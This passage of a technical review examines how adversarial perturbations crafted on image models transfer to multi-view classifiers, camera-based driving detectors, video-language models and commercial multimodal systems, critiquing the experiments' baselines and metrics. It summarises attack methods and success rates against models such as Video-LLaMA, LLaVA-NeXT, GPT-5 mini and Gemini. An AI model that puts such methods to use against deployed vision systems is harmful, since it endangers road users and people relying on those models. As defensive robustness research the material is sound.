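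The damage grew faster as more views changed. In a white-box test that changed the most important views first, MVCNN lost 20 points or a little more after seven views, so the last five accounted for most of the 62-point drop. One would expect this if much of the damage came from erasing features, since erasure works only once every view with a strong copy of a feature has lost it.

When the attack changed all twelve views, the transferred version did about half as much damage as the white-box version. This is a good result for image surrogates, but Sun and Sun assume that the attacker knows the single-view network on which the multi-view model is based, which they call a "mild assumption". Their surrogates and target had the same architecture (VGG11) and the same ImageNet starting weights, and were trained on pictures of the same objects, so the test is close to the shared-encoder case.

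The network trained on all the views joined together was an exception. It received the same views as MVCNN but was a much worse surrogate than twelve networks each trained on one angle. Matching how the target processes each picture seems to have mattered more than having all the views at once.

Sun and Sun also conclude that multi-view models are more robust than single-view ones, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compare single-view networks, which lost at least 58 points, with MVCNN, which lost at most 31. But the single-view losses come from white-box attacks, while the MVCNN losses come from transfer attacks. Under white-box attacks on every view, MVCNN lost about 62 points, within the single-view range of 58 to 69. Its advantage is that the attacker has to alter many pictures rather than one.

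The size of the changes is also uncertain, because Sun and Sun set ε to 0.1 without clearly stating the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, well above the conventional 16. But one of their formulas implies values up to 255, in which case 0.1 would be too small to alter a stored image.

### Photo-trained surrogates against MVCNN

Naseer and colleagues used surrogates that were less closely related to the target. They used the same five image transformers as in their attacks on video models to attack two versions of MVCNN, both trained on ModelNet40. One version classified shaded renderings, which look like grey photographs of a plastic model. The other classified depth renderings, in which the brightness of each pixel represents distance from the camera. The budget was again ε = 16. The table gives the accuracy of each version after attacks from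 DINO.

| Attack from DINO | Depth, no prompts | Depth, prompts | Shaded, no prompts | Shaded, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 92.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| One step (FGSM) | 15.2% | 15.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| Many steps (PGD) | 33.1% | 28.9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Many steps, momentum | 19.7% | 19.4% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Many steps, momentum and input diversity | 19.0% | 18.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |

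The most elaborate attack, with unprompted DINO as the surrogate, overturned about 80% of the correct answers on depth renderings but only 15% on shaded ones. The closely related surrogates of Sun and Sun overturned about a third of the correct answers on shaded renderings, though they may have had a larger budget.

The prompts barely helped. They changed the results of the most elaborate attack by less than two points, and with some combinations of surrogate and attack they made the results slightly worse. The largest gain for DINO was about four points, with PGD on depth renderings. Against TimeSformer on UCF-101, adding prompts had improved results by 10 to 24 points.

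A weak surrogate can't explain this result. With prompts, DINO classified about 90% of the objects correctly from either kind of rendering, so it had learned the task well, unlike the models adapted to Something-Something-V2. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the result on shaded renderings either, because MVCNN still got about 80% of them right.

The small gain is also evidence against the view that the target's data and labels explain the improvement on video, since the prompted attacker had both here too. But this evidence is weak, because the renderings show lone objects without backgrounds such as a swimming pool or pitcher's mound, so the prompts have fewer links between backgrounds and labels to learn. The gain may also be small because MVCNN merges its inputs with a simple maximum, and prompts may help most when the target compares its inputs in a more complex way.

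### Why depth renderings were so much easier to attack

Naseer and colleagues note that the network trained on shaded views was more robust but don't explain why. Shaded renderings look more like photographs than depth renderings do, so if the difference came from how many features each network shares with the photo-trained surrogates, the network trained on shaded views should have been easier to attack.

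How well the surrogates had learned the two formats doesn't explain the gap either. Unprompted DINO hadn't been trained on either format, and prompted DINO classified both about equally well.

A more promising explanation is that the depth network was sensitive to almost any disturbance. In a depth picture, a flat surface appears as a smooth ramp of brightness. Adding or subtracting up to 16 at each pixel makes the ramp look like a rough surface, which the network may never have seen in training. The change can also be large compared with the object's range of depths. If those depths spanned only 64 of the 256 brightness levels, a shift of 16 would equal a quarter of the range. In a shaded picture, brightness already varies with the angle of the surface to the light, so a network trained on shaded pictures may have learned to tolerate more variation.

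The one-step results fit this explanation. If the depth network reacts to any change that uses the full budget, it should hardly matter which model computed the direction. Without prompts, attacks from all five surrogates reduced the depth network's accuracy to between 15.2% and 17.3%. Even CLIP, the weakest surrogate against most of the video targets, reduced it to 15.8%. The choice of surrogate made more difference on shaded renderings, where accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 81.4%.

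FGSM did the most damage of the four attacks on both kinds of rendering, as it had against the 3D ResNet. As with the video targets, a test with random noise would show how much of the damage is due to transfer. A white-box attack on both networks would show whether the shaded version is harder to attack in general or only with these surrogates. Without these comparisons, the depth result is weak evidence of transfer despite its size. The shaded result is more useful, and its effect is modest.

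### Detectors that build an overhead map

Cars with several cameras pose a different problem, because the software has to locate nearby vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions. In nuScenes, the driving dataset used in most of these tests, six cameras point outwards around the car. Many recent detectors combine the images into an overhead map, known as a bird's-eye view. BEVDet estimates the distance of each image feature and uses it to place the feature on the map. BEVDepth does the same, but learns distances with the help of laser measurements. BEVFormer, a transformer, works in the opposite direction. For each place on the map, it looks up the matching positions in the camera images, and it also reuses its map from earlier moments.

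The views in these systems overlap much less than those in MVCNN. Most objects appear in only one camera at a time, so clean views can rarely compensate for an altered one, as the other eleven can in MVCNN.

The detectors are also very sensitive to white-box attacks. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied a one-step attack with ε = 1, a sixteenth of the usual budget. It reduced BEVFormer's mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100, from 37.0 to 6.3. The mAP of FCOS3D, which examines each camera image separately, fell from 29.8 to 16.9.

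Zhu and colleagues investigated why overhead maps seemed to make detectors more vulnerable. They compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, which has the same image network but doesn't build an explicit map. A white-box attack disturbed the image features of both by almost the same amount, so the difference had to arise later. In BEVFormer, activity appeared in empty parts of the map and the detector reported objects that weren't there, though Zhu and colleagues base this on visual inspection of examples. This resembles the weakness of view pooling, in that a false feature in an otherwise empty place meets no competing evidence.

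In transfer tests among seven detectors, pixel changes made to attack one model worked better on others with similar architectures. Whether a model built an overhead map made little difference, which suggests that a surrogate doesn't need to reproduce the map. This is encouraging for the claim about image surrogates, but the surrogates tested were all 3D object detectors, some of them multi-camera systems, and similarity of architecture still mattered.

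Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest test with single-image surrogates in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*. To test transfer, they used visible patches rather than small pixel changes. They trained one square pattern on many driving scenes so that a detector would label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. They then pasted the pattern onto the centre of each object in new scenes, resized to fit, and ran other detectors on the altered scenes.

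Patches made on the single-image detectors FCOS3D and PGD-Det transferred well, even to multi-camera systems. A patch made on FCOS3D lowered the mAP of PETR, a multi-camera transformer, by more than 70%. Patches made on the multi-camera systems BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly. In these tests, single-image surrogates did better than some specialised ones, which goes beyond the modest version of the claim.

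Xie and colleagues also included a control that many of the video tests lacked. A patch hides part of the object it covers, so they measured each drop against a patch of the same size with a random pattern. The 70% is therefore the effect of the pattern alone.

FCOS3D takes one image at a time, but it isn't a general-purpose image model, because it learned 3D detection from the same driving dataset as the targets. The attack therefore still needs a specialised driving model as its surrogate, though not a multi-camera one. Xie and colleagues also tested changes limited to ε = 5, but only as white-box attacks, so their transfer results apply only to conspicuous patches.

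The patches did less damage to BEVDet and BEVDepth, and image size may be part of the reason. These two detectors worked at about 704 by 256 pixels, whereas FCOS3D and PGD-Det took images of 1,600 by 900 and PETR took 1,408 by 512. Fine details that fooled a high-resolution detector may have blurred away at the smaller size. A shared image network was evidently not enough for strong transfer, because the tested versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth used ResNet-101, as FCOS3D did, yet the patches hurt them less than the tested PETR, which used ResNet-50.

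Clean earlier frames helped detectors much as clean views help MVCNN. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth that also used an earlier frame kept more of their performance. BEVDepth's average nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and movement, was 21.4 out of 100 with the earlier frame and 14.9 without it. The advantage disappeared when they attacked every frame. BEVFormer then scored 14.5 with its memory of earlier frames and 15.9 without it, apparently because errors built up in the memory.

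### Changes that a real object could carry

Most of the attacks on MVCNN alter each picture separately. This makes sense if the attacker controls the image files, but the altered pictures may not correspond to any physical object. For example, if a point on a chair's back is visible from two angles, the attack might brighten it by 16 in one picture and darken it by 16 in the other, and painting the chair could not produce both changes.

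The requirement is easy to state. Let πᵢ(p) be the pixel at which camera i sees the surface point p, and let δᵢ be the change to that camera's picture. For a change that comes from paint or a sticker, and leaving aside lighting and reflections,

$$\delta_i(\pi_i(p)) \approx \delta_j(\pi_j(p))$$

for every pair of cameras i and j that can see p. Pixels that show the background can't change at all. An attacker who edits files has a free choice at every pixel of every picture. Someone who paints the object chooses one colour for each point on its surface, and that colour has to work from all the angles at once.

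Using the same pattern in every picture doesn't solve the problem. In *One Noise to Rule Them All*, Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024) crafted one noise pattern for several views of an object and tested it on unseen views. At ε = 15, it reduced the classifier's average score for the correct label from 0.65 to 0.09. But the pattern stays fixed in the picture as the camera moves, whereas a mark on the object would shift and change shape. The experiment also doesn't test view pooling, because the classifier took one picture at a time, or transfer between models, because the noise was crafted on the same model it was tested on.

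To enforce the geometry directly, Zhu and colleagues gave each patch a position and size on a three-dimensional object, then used the known camera positions to work out how it would look in each image. An object near the edge of two cameras' views therefore carried the same patch in both images, seen from different angles. In a further test, each object kept its patch throughout a driving scene. The table compares the nuScenes detection score from that test with the score from one in which the attacker could make a new flat patch for every object in every frame. The patches covered about 5% of an object.

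| Detector | No patch | New flat patch in every frame | One 3D patch per object for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (single-image) | 37.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| BEVDet | 37.2 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| BEVDepth | 40.4 | 9.1 | 17.7 |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 16.8 | 28.3 |
| BEVFormer | 47.9 | 15.9 | 35.0 |

Every detector did better when the patches had to stay the same, and BEVFormer kept more than twice as much of its score as when they could change. Zhu and colleagues credit its use of earlier frames. The two tests also placed the patches differently, so consistency may not explain the whole difference. Even so, attacks that redraw the patch in every frame probably overstate what a sticker on a car could do. All the results in the table are white-box, so an attacker working from a surrogate would presumably do even worse.

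*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) places an object next to the cars instead of altering them. The object starts as a grey cylinder about two metres tall, and the attack adjusts its colours and, slightly, its shape until nearby vehicles become hard to detect. The same design has to work in every scene. The software draws it into all the camera images with the correct perspective and hides any part that a nearer object would block.

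Li and colleagues also ran the detectors with a plain grey cylinder in the same place. With realistic occlusion, the plain cylinder reduced BEVDet's mAP from 30.9 to 27.5, and the adversarial one reduced it to 16.0, so more than a fifth of the total drop came from having any object there. The adversarial cylinder caused BEVDet to miss 45% of the vehicles it had found beside the plain one. This figure rose to 61% when the software drew the whole cylinder even where a car should have hidden part of it. For BEVFormer, the figures were 25% and 41%. Poor 3D realism can thus make an attack look considerably stronger than it is.

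Those results are white-box, but Li and colleagues also tested how well the finished objects transferred to other detectors, without applying realistic blocking. The table gives the target detector's mAP.

| Target | Plain cylinder | Crafted on BEVDet | Crafted on BEVDet4D | Crafted on BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 26.3 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| BEVDet4D | 27.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
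| BEVFormer | 34.0 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 16.5 |

Objects transferred well between BEVDet and BEVDet4D, which is unsurprising because BEVDet4D is BEVDet with information from an earlier frame added. Objects crafted on these two detectors transferred much less well to BEVFormer, lowering its mAP by about 17%, compared with 51% for an object crafted on BEVFormer itself.

All three surrogates were multi-camera systems, so the experiment did not test whether an image model would be enough. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, did not test this either, because its surrogate came from the multi-camera BEVDet family. Its attack, which interfered with a laser scanner as well as the cameras, reduced BEVFormer's mAP for cars from 24 to 7 in a driving simulator.

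One SABER result suggests that a single-image surrogate could work. Changing only the cylinder's shape had little effect on BEVDet, whose mAP fell from 26.3 to 25.2. Changing only its colours lowered the mAP to 13.6, nearly as low as changing both. Image models process colours and textures, so the attack may not depend on anything specific to multi-camera systems.

Other observations suggest that the map itself also matters. Li and colleagues printed the pattern, wrapped it around a cylinder and photographed it beside parked cars, moving one camera through six positions to imitate a car's six cameras. In one scene the cylinder was visible only on the right, yet the detector's output for the left-hand view changed too. An attacker whose surrogate handles one image at a time could cause this effect by luck but could not aim for it. This was a single example in a small demonstration, and Li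 and colleagues report that the printed object worked less well than the digital one, mainly because the printer could not reproduce the digital colours.

One could easily test this directly with the same equipment by optimising the cylinder's colours on FCOS3D, or on an ordinary photo classifier, and placing the result in the same scenes beside the same cars. Comparing the damage with that from the objects crafted on BEVDet would show what a multi-camera surrogate adds.

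## Tests on video-language models and commercial systems

A video-language model answers questions about a clip in ordinary sentences. If it is shown the baseball clip and asked "What is the child doing?", it should reply with something like "throwing a ball". Like MVCNN, many of these models process each picture with an image network and then combine the results. An attacker may be able to download that same image network and use it as the surrogate.

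### From frames to answers

The model first picks a small number of frames x₁ to xₙ from the clip. An image encoder E turns each frame into features, and a projector P converts the features into a form that a language model can read. The language model L then writes an answer from these features and the question q:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(P(E(x_1), \ldots, E(x_n)),\ q\big)$$

Designs differ in how they handle time. Chat-UniVi groups frames into events, Video-LLaMA encodes the order of the frames, and Video-ChatGPT averages features over time. Other models replace E with a video encoder.

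*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) identifies the vision encoder, often CLIP, as the component that makes these systems vulnerable to attacks through pixels. If the surrogate is the vision encoder E itself, the attacker lacks knowledge only of P and L, which is the favourable case in the gradient-mismatch theorem. Success in this case is weak evidence that attacks transfer from images to video, because the component under attack is an image model.

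### Frames the attacker can't predict

The attacker usually doesn't know which frames the target will sample. Suppose the attacker alters 30% of a clip's frames and the target samples eight at random. On average, 2.4 of the eight will be altered, and the chance that all eight are altered is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000.

Linhao Huang and colleagues measured the effect in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* by running FMM, a white-box attack that alters only selected frames, on Video-LLaMA, which uses at most eight frames per clip. With 10% of the clip altered, the model's input included 1.35 altered frames on average and the attack succeeded 23% of the time. The success rate rose to only 34% with half the clip altered, then to 58% with 90% altered and 64% with every frame altered. A few clean frames evidently protect the model's answer, as clean views protected MVCNN.

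Averaging features over time has a similar effect. If an attack shifts the features of m frames out of n by the same amount s, the average moves by only ms/n. *VidDoS* (2026) describes frame sampling and pooling as a filter that weakens noise spread across the whole picture. For models that take several separate images, *LAMP* (2026) reports that conventional attacks fail unless the attacker can alter every image.

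Huang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the clip into short segments, compute a perturbation for the first frame of each, and copy it to the rest of the segment. At their usual setting, a 300-frame clip has 90 segments, so each perturbation covers three or four frames. This method raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 58.0%. Adjusting the copies to follow movement was less effective, at 42.7%, so the attack benefited from covering every frame rather than from tracking motion.

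### Four open models, sorted by encoder

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that attacks on video-language models are rarer than attacks on still-image models, and that evaluation is fragmented. The test by Huang and colleagues is the most relevant to image surrogates. Their main surrogate was BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a Q-Former, a projector that aligns pictures and text. The attack pushes the features of both components away from their clean values, and also pushes the projected features away from a sentence containing the right answer. The perturbation budget was ε = 16.

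The attacks targeted four video-language models on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, two collections of short clips with questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The average success rate was 58.0% on MSVD-QA. The abstract gives 58.3% for MSRVTT-QA, but the results for the four models average 60.8%.

Those averages combine two groups of target models. VideoChat and Video-LLaMA reuse BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former in their published designs, while Chat-UniVi and the version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video in this test use encoders from the CLIP family. Huang and colleagues do not separate the targets this way.

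| Target | Image encoder | Success, MSVD-QA | Accuracy, MSVD-QA | Success, MSRVTT-QA | Accuracy, MSRVTT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat | BLIP-2's | 63.1% | 60.2% → 26.1% | 62.4% | 38.9% → 18.7% |
| Video-LLaMA | BLIP-2's | 74.9% | 53.8% → 17.1% | 79.0% | 31.4% → 10.7% |
| Chat-UniVi | CLIP family | 48.4% | 60.9% → 34.7% | 47.9% | 39.6% → 28.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | CLIP family | 45.5% | 49.0% → 29.3% | 53.8% | 29.2% → 19.3% |

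VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two targets that share BLIP-2's encoder, were clearly easier to fool. The difference was larger when Huang and colleagues reused the altered videos and asked the models for captions. On a scale of 0 to 100, VideoChat's caption score fell from 54 to 7 and Video-LLaMA's from 52 to 4. Chat-UniVi's score fell from 60 to 22 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's from 62 to 38.

Huang and colleagues also tracked how the features of BLIP-2 and each target model changed during the attack, as Wei and colleagues had done for video classifiers. The correlation between BLIP-2's changes and the target's was exactly 1 for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, and slightly lower for the other two targets. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that stronger correlation means better transfer. A shared encoder explains the correlation of 1 more directly, since the same network computes the same features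 from the same pixels.

Sharing doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Huang and colleagues also tried the image-language model LLaVA, whose encoder comes from CLIP, and ran the original image-to-video attack on CLIP alone. The table averages their MSVD-QA results over each pair of targets.

| Surrogate | Targets with CLIP-family encoders | Targets with BLIP-2's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone, original image-to-video attack | 32.8% | 38.8% |
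| LLaVA (CLIP encoder) | 42.3% | 53.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 47.0% | 69.0% |

VideoChat and Video-LLaMA were the easier pair to attack with every surrogate, including those built on CLIP. Replacing LLaVA with BLIP-2 as the surrogate added about 15 points on this pair and 5 on the other, so the components this pair shares with BLIP-2 may account for about 10 points. This is only an estimate, because the LLaVA attack also lacks the term that compares images with text.

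The results are more informative when the surrogate and target have different encoders. Attacks built on BLIP-2 changed 47% of correct answers from the CLIP-based targets, and attacks built on LLaVA changed 53.5% of those from the BLIP-2-based targets. An attack built on an image-language model can therefore mislead a video-language model that uses a different encoder. But these targets also encode frames with image networks, so the attacks mostly transferred from one image encoder to another.

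### Attack design and unstable answers

A shared encoder doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer well. Huang and colleagues crafted a video-based attack on Video-LLaMA and tested it on VideoChat, which has the same image encoder. It succeeded 15.1% of the time, and only 17.5% when they copied the perturbations to every frame. An attack crafted on BLIP-2 succeeded against the same target 63.1% of the time. This fits their view that attacks on video encoders overfit.

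Image surrogates did far better than video surrogates in these tests, but the attack methods also differed. Nobody ran the BLIP-2 attack's objective on a video-language surrogate. The results with CLIP and LLaVA show how much the attack method could matter. Although these two surrogates have closely related encoders, the newer attack using LLaVA averaged 47.9% across all four targets, compared with 35.8% for the older attack using CLIP.

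The surrogate also contains little information about time. Part of the objective averages the frame features over the clip, and this average is the same whether a throw is played forwards or backwards. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as implicitly including temporal information. Knowing the right answer helped the attacker only slightly. In a test with fewer key frames, replacing the sentence containing the answer with the question alone lowered average success from 49.4% to 48.3%.

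A success rate of around 30% against Video-LLaMA may represent no real damage. On MSRVTT-QA, FMM attacks crafted on Chat-UniVi had a 32.5% success rate against Video-LLaMA, yet the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. About as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The language model may have been unsure of many answers, or the judge may have been inconsistent.

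This casts doubt on the weaker results. The original image-to-video attack on CLIP had a success rate of 36.2% against Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA, but accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 30.2%. Attacks on CLIP also transferred poorly to video classifiers in the work of Naseer and colleagues. The BLIP-2 attack reduced accuracy much more, even on Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which have other encoders. Their accuracy fell by 43% and 40% of its original value on MSVD-QA, and by 28% and 34% on MSRVTT-QA.

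The average success rate of the BLIP-2 attack on MSVD-QA also fell with the perturbation budget, from 70% at ε = 32 to 41% at ε = 8 and 18% at ε = 2. The 18% rate is about the same as FMM's average at ε = 16, so it may be mostly ordinary variation in the answers.

### Attacking the target's own encoder

Hui Lu and colleagues tested the shared-encoder case in *From Pretrain to Pain*, where the attacker knows neither the target's task nor its training data. Their attack extends the momentum method with a term that compares clean and altered frames and another meant to disrupt continuity between neighbouring frames.

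They used SigLIP as the surrogate for LLaVA-NeXT and list it among video foundation models, but it is an image encoder trained on captioned images, like CLIP. They tested the attack on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a budget of ε = 8, half that of Huang and colleagues.

| Attack on LLaVA-NeXT | Action recognition | Action prediction | Procedure understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer (general-purpose) | 32.4% | 38.6% | 25.6% |
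| AnyAttack (general-purpose) | 22.5% | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| Many steps, on SigLIP | 38.0% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Many steps with momentum, on SigLIP | 67.6% | 70.0% | 39.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, on SigLIP | 76.1% | 68.6% | 39.5% |

The full attack averaged 61.39%, compared with 59.05% for ordinary momentum. Lu and colleagues used 100 clips per task, and the percentages are consistent with 71, 70 and 43 correct answers before the attack. If those counts are right, the full attack overturned 119 of the 184 correct answers and ordinary momentum overturned 114. A difference of five answers is too small to attribute to the added terms. On MVBench, a larger benchmark, the averages with the same surrogate and target were also close, at 52.75% and 51.51%.

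X-Transfer and AnyAttack averaged 32.18% and 33.66%. X-Transfer uses a large collection of surrogates, while AnyAttack trains a network to produce perturbations, and neither is tailored to the encoder inside LLaVA-NeXT. The shared encoder alone does not explain the difference of nearly 30 points, because the plain many-step attack on SigLIP also had that encoder and averaged only 36.86%. Most of the advantage appeared once momentum was added, so the right encoder helped much only when combined with a suitable attack.

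In the other two pairings, the surrogate and the target also share a component. An attack on the LanguageBind encoder averaged 53.87% against Video-LLaVA, which uses that encoder. An attack on a Q-Former averaged 48.42% against VideoChat2, little better than the momentum attack's 47.02%. All three pairings share a component, so none of the results shows whether a surrogate works on a system that has no parts in common with it.

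A separate experiment used VideoMAE, a video encoder, to attack four systems built on it that find when actions start and stop in a long video. Three of the systems kept VideoMAE frozen, while the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tuned it. The attack reduced the mean average precision of the three frozen systems from about 50 to below 0.5, and that of AdaTAD from 53.2 to 4.1. When the attack used ordinary momentum, the frozen systems fell to about 7 and AdaTAD to 19.2. Fine-tuning may have given AdaTAD some protection, although other differences between the systems could also have contributed.

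### Questions that depend on motion

The MSVD-QA question "What is the man doing?", with the answer "eat", could be answered from one frame, and the single-frame bias discussed earlier suggests that many video questions are similar. A successful attack on such questions doesn't show that an image surrogate can disrupt a model's understanding of motion.

SEEDBench's procedure-understanding questions are a harder test because they concern the steps of an activity. The attacks by Lu and colleagues overturned 21% to 40% of correct answers on these questions, against 57% to 76% for action recognition. Lucky guesses may explain part of this gap. The models answered only about a third to two-fifths of the procedure questions correctly before the attack, and guessing among the four options would get a quarter right. A guess that doesn't depend on the clip will survive any change to it, so the lower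 rate does not by itself show that motion protects the target.

MVBench groups temporal questions by type. The attack from SigLIP hurt LLaVA-NeXT most on questions about which way something was moving, overturning 77% of its correct answers. Even the plain many-step attack overturned 66%. SigLIP processes frames one at a time, so it has no motion cues. But LLaVA-NeXT must compare frame features to work out the direction, and damaging those features seems to have been enough to cause the errors. The nonlinear example earlier in this report, with an edge weakened in two frames, predicts this kind of effect.

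Video-LLaVA gave the opposite result. The attack generated with LanguageBind, which handles video, overturned 18% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers about direction but 79% of those about fine-grained actions. The percentages are consistent with 50 correct answers about direction before the attack, compared with 79 for LLaVA-NeXT. If both models answered the same questions, Video-LLaVA was probably guessing more often. The results from the two models don't support a general rule that questions about motion are harder to attack.

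Huang and colleagues also scored answers for temporal understanding on a scale of 1 to 5. The four models scored only 1.5 to 2.0 on clean clips, so their scores could not drop far, and the attack lowered them by 0.3 to 0.6. A good test of motion needs a target model that answers the questions reliably on clean clips.

### Descriptions of driving scenes

In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested an attack with an image stage followed by a video stage on three models asked to describe dashboard videos. The first stage used TCL, an image-and-text model, to alter objects in selected frames, with a perturbation budget of ε = 32. The second used LanguageBind to alter areas where detected objects had moved, with ε = 16.

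| Target | Image stage, BDD100K | Both stages, BDD100K | Image stage, nuScenes | Both stages, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

This appears to be strong evidence that image surrogates fall short and that temporal information makes up the difference. Video-LLaVA contains LanguageBind, so its result is a shared-encoder case. Qwen2.5-VL has a different encoder, yet the second stage raised the attack success rate against it by about as much on BDD100K and by more on nuScenes. Encoder sharing is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

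The second stage also changed the frames further, lowering their average similarity to the originals on BDD100K from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Bin Jahlan and colleagues did not compare this stage with an equally large change made using an image model. They did run ordinary PGD on TCL, which succeeded against Video-LLaVA 47.2% of the time, compared with 32.6% for their own image stage. Their image stage was therefore a weak example of an image-surrogate attack, at least against Video-LLaVA.

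A more basic problem is the definition of success. The researchers compared each model's descriptions before and after the attack, and counted the attack as successful whenever the overlap in words fell below half. "The car is driving forward slowly" and "The car moves ahead at low speed" mean nearly the same thing but share only two of eleven different words, so changing one to the other would count as a success. The researchers also queried each model only once with the clean video and once with the altered one, so they did not measure how much a model's descriptions of the same video normally vary.

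The wording rule could also affect the ranking of targets. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialised training made Dolphins, a driving model, more robust, and they also note that it has learned a driving vocabulary. If Dolphins reuses the same phrases for many scenes, its descriptions will overlap even when one is wrong.

### CLIP as one surrogate for many classifiers

The strongest evidence for a single general-purpose surrogate is the CLIP-based attack on still images by Xu and colleagues, described earlier. It targeted ordinary photo classifiers that do not contain CLIP, so it tests transfer between unrelated models better than most of the experiments on video-language systems do.

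An attack designed for CLIP as the surrogate had an average success rate of 69.7% on seven families of ImageNet classifiers. Three earlier attacks reached only 9% to 28% with CLIP, but 41% to 67% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP was therefore competitive with a surrogate trained on the classifiers' own dataset, but only under the attack designed for it.

The choice of general-purpose model also mattered. The same attack averaged 65.0% with ImageBind, which links several kinds of data, and 51.5% with SigLIP. Against vision transformers, the gap was much wider, with 63.4% for CLIP and 14.7% for SigLIP. SigLIP did well against LLaVA-NeXT, but there it was part of the target.

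These experiments used ε = 32, twice the usual budget in video work. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded much more often, reducing ε to 16 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. The attacker also had to know the names of the target's labels.

### Commercial systems

Evidence on commercial systems that process video is very limited. Lu and colleagues report attacks on action recognition in two such systems, with SigLIP as the surrogate and ε = 16. The attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% of the time on GPT-5 mini. On LLaVA-NeXT, the success rate was 76.1% with half that budget. One possible reason for the difference is that the commercial systems' encoders are less similar to the surrogate, but those encoders are not public.

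Lu and colleagues give no baseline for either figure, such as the rate for random noise or another attack on the same system, and the samples contained at most 100 clips. Answers from open models can change without any loss of accuracy, so the results show that some answers changed under attack but not how many changed because of it.

Tests on still images cover more systems. Xu and colleagues used 100 photographs, each perturbed to suggest a hen. They counted a success whenever the model named the hen, even if it also named the real subject. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions and asked whether they matched. The table gives its results for an existing attack, SGA, crafted on the image-and-text model ALBEF.

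| Test | Input | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Video | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Video | GPT-5 mini | 33.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Photograph | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% |
| Xu and colleagues | Photograph | GPT-4 | 64% |
| Xu and colleagues | Photograph | GPT-4o | 54% |
| *On Success and Simplicity* | Photograph and caption | GPT-4.1 nano | 69.0% |
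| *On Success and Simplicity* | Photograph and caption | GPT-4.1 mini | 68.6% |
| *On Success and Simplicity* | Photograph and caption | GPT-5 nano | 32.9% |
| *On Success and Simplicity* | Photograph and caption | GPT-5 mini | 47.4% |

The three tests define success differently, so results can be compared reliably only within each test. GPT-5 nano and mini resisted the caption attack better than their predecessors. In the hen test, GPT-4o named only the hen in 16% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52%. In another 24%, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer over the real picture, which Xu and colleagues counted as a detected attack rather than a success.

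Four earlier attacks transferred poorly to the language models in that test, succeeding no more than 11% of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) similarly describes direct transfer to commercial models as weaker because they differ more from the surrogate. It therefore combined several surrogates with input diversity in its still-image tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. *One Attack to Fool Them All* attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods partly to their reliance on the surrogate's final layer, which makes them overfit.

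Tests on newer systems seem to be confined to still images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows examples in which GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong descriptions of altered pictures. In one example, all three systems tested described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, not success rates, and they don't show how the same systems would handle an altered video.

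## Tests on quality metrics, fused sensors, infrared and video generators

All the targets so far have used photographs, video frames or camera views. Taken literally, "universal surrogates" would also cover systems that use laser scans, heat or sound. An image model can't attack these systems by itself. Its gradients are only for pixels, so they can't be used to decide how to move a laser point or alter a sound wave.

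### What a bridge has to do

The attacker therefore needs a bridge, some way of turning a change to an image into a change to the other kind of input. Suppose the attacker controls an object in the world, described by numbers s for its shape and paint. A camera turns s into an image x, a laser scanner turns it into a set of points u, and the target uses both. A small change Δs then changes the target's loss by roughly

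$$\Delta\ell \approx \nabla_x\ell\cdot J_x\,\Delta s + \nabla_u\ell\cdot J_u\,\Delta s$$

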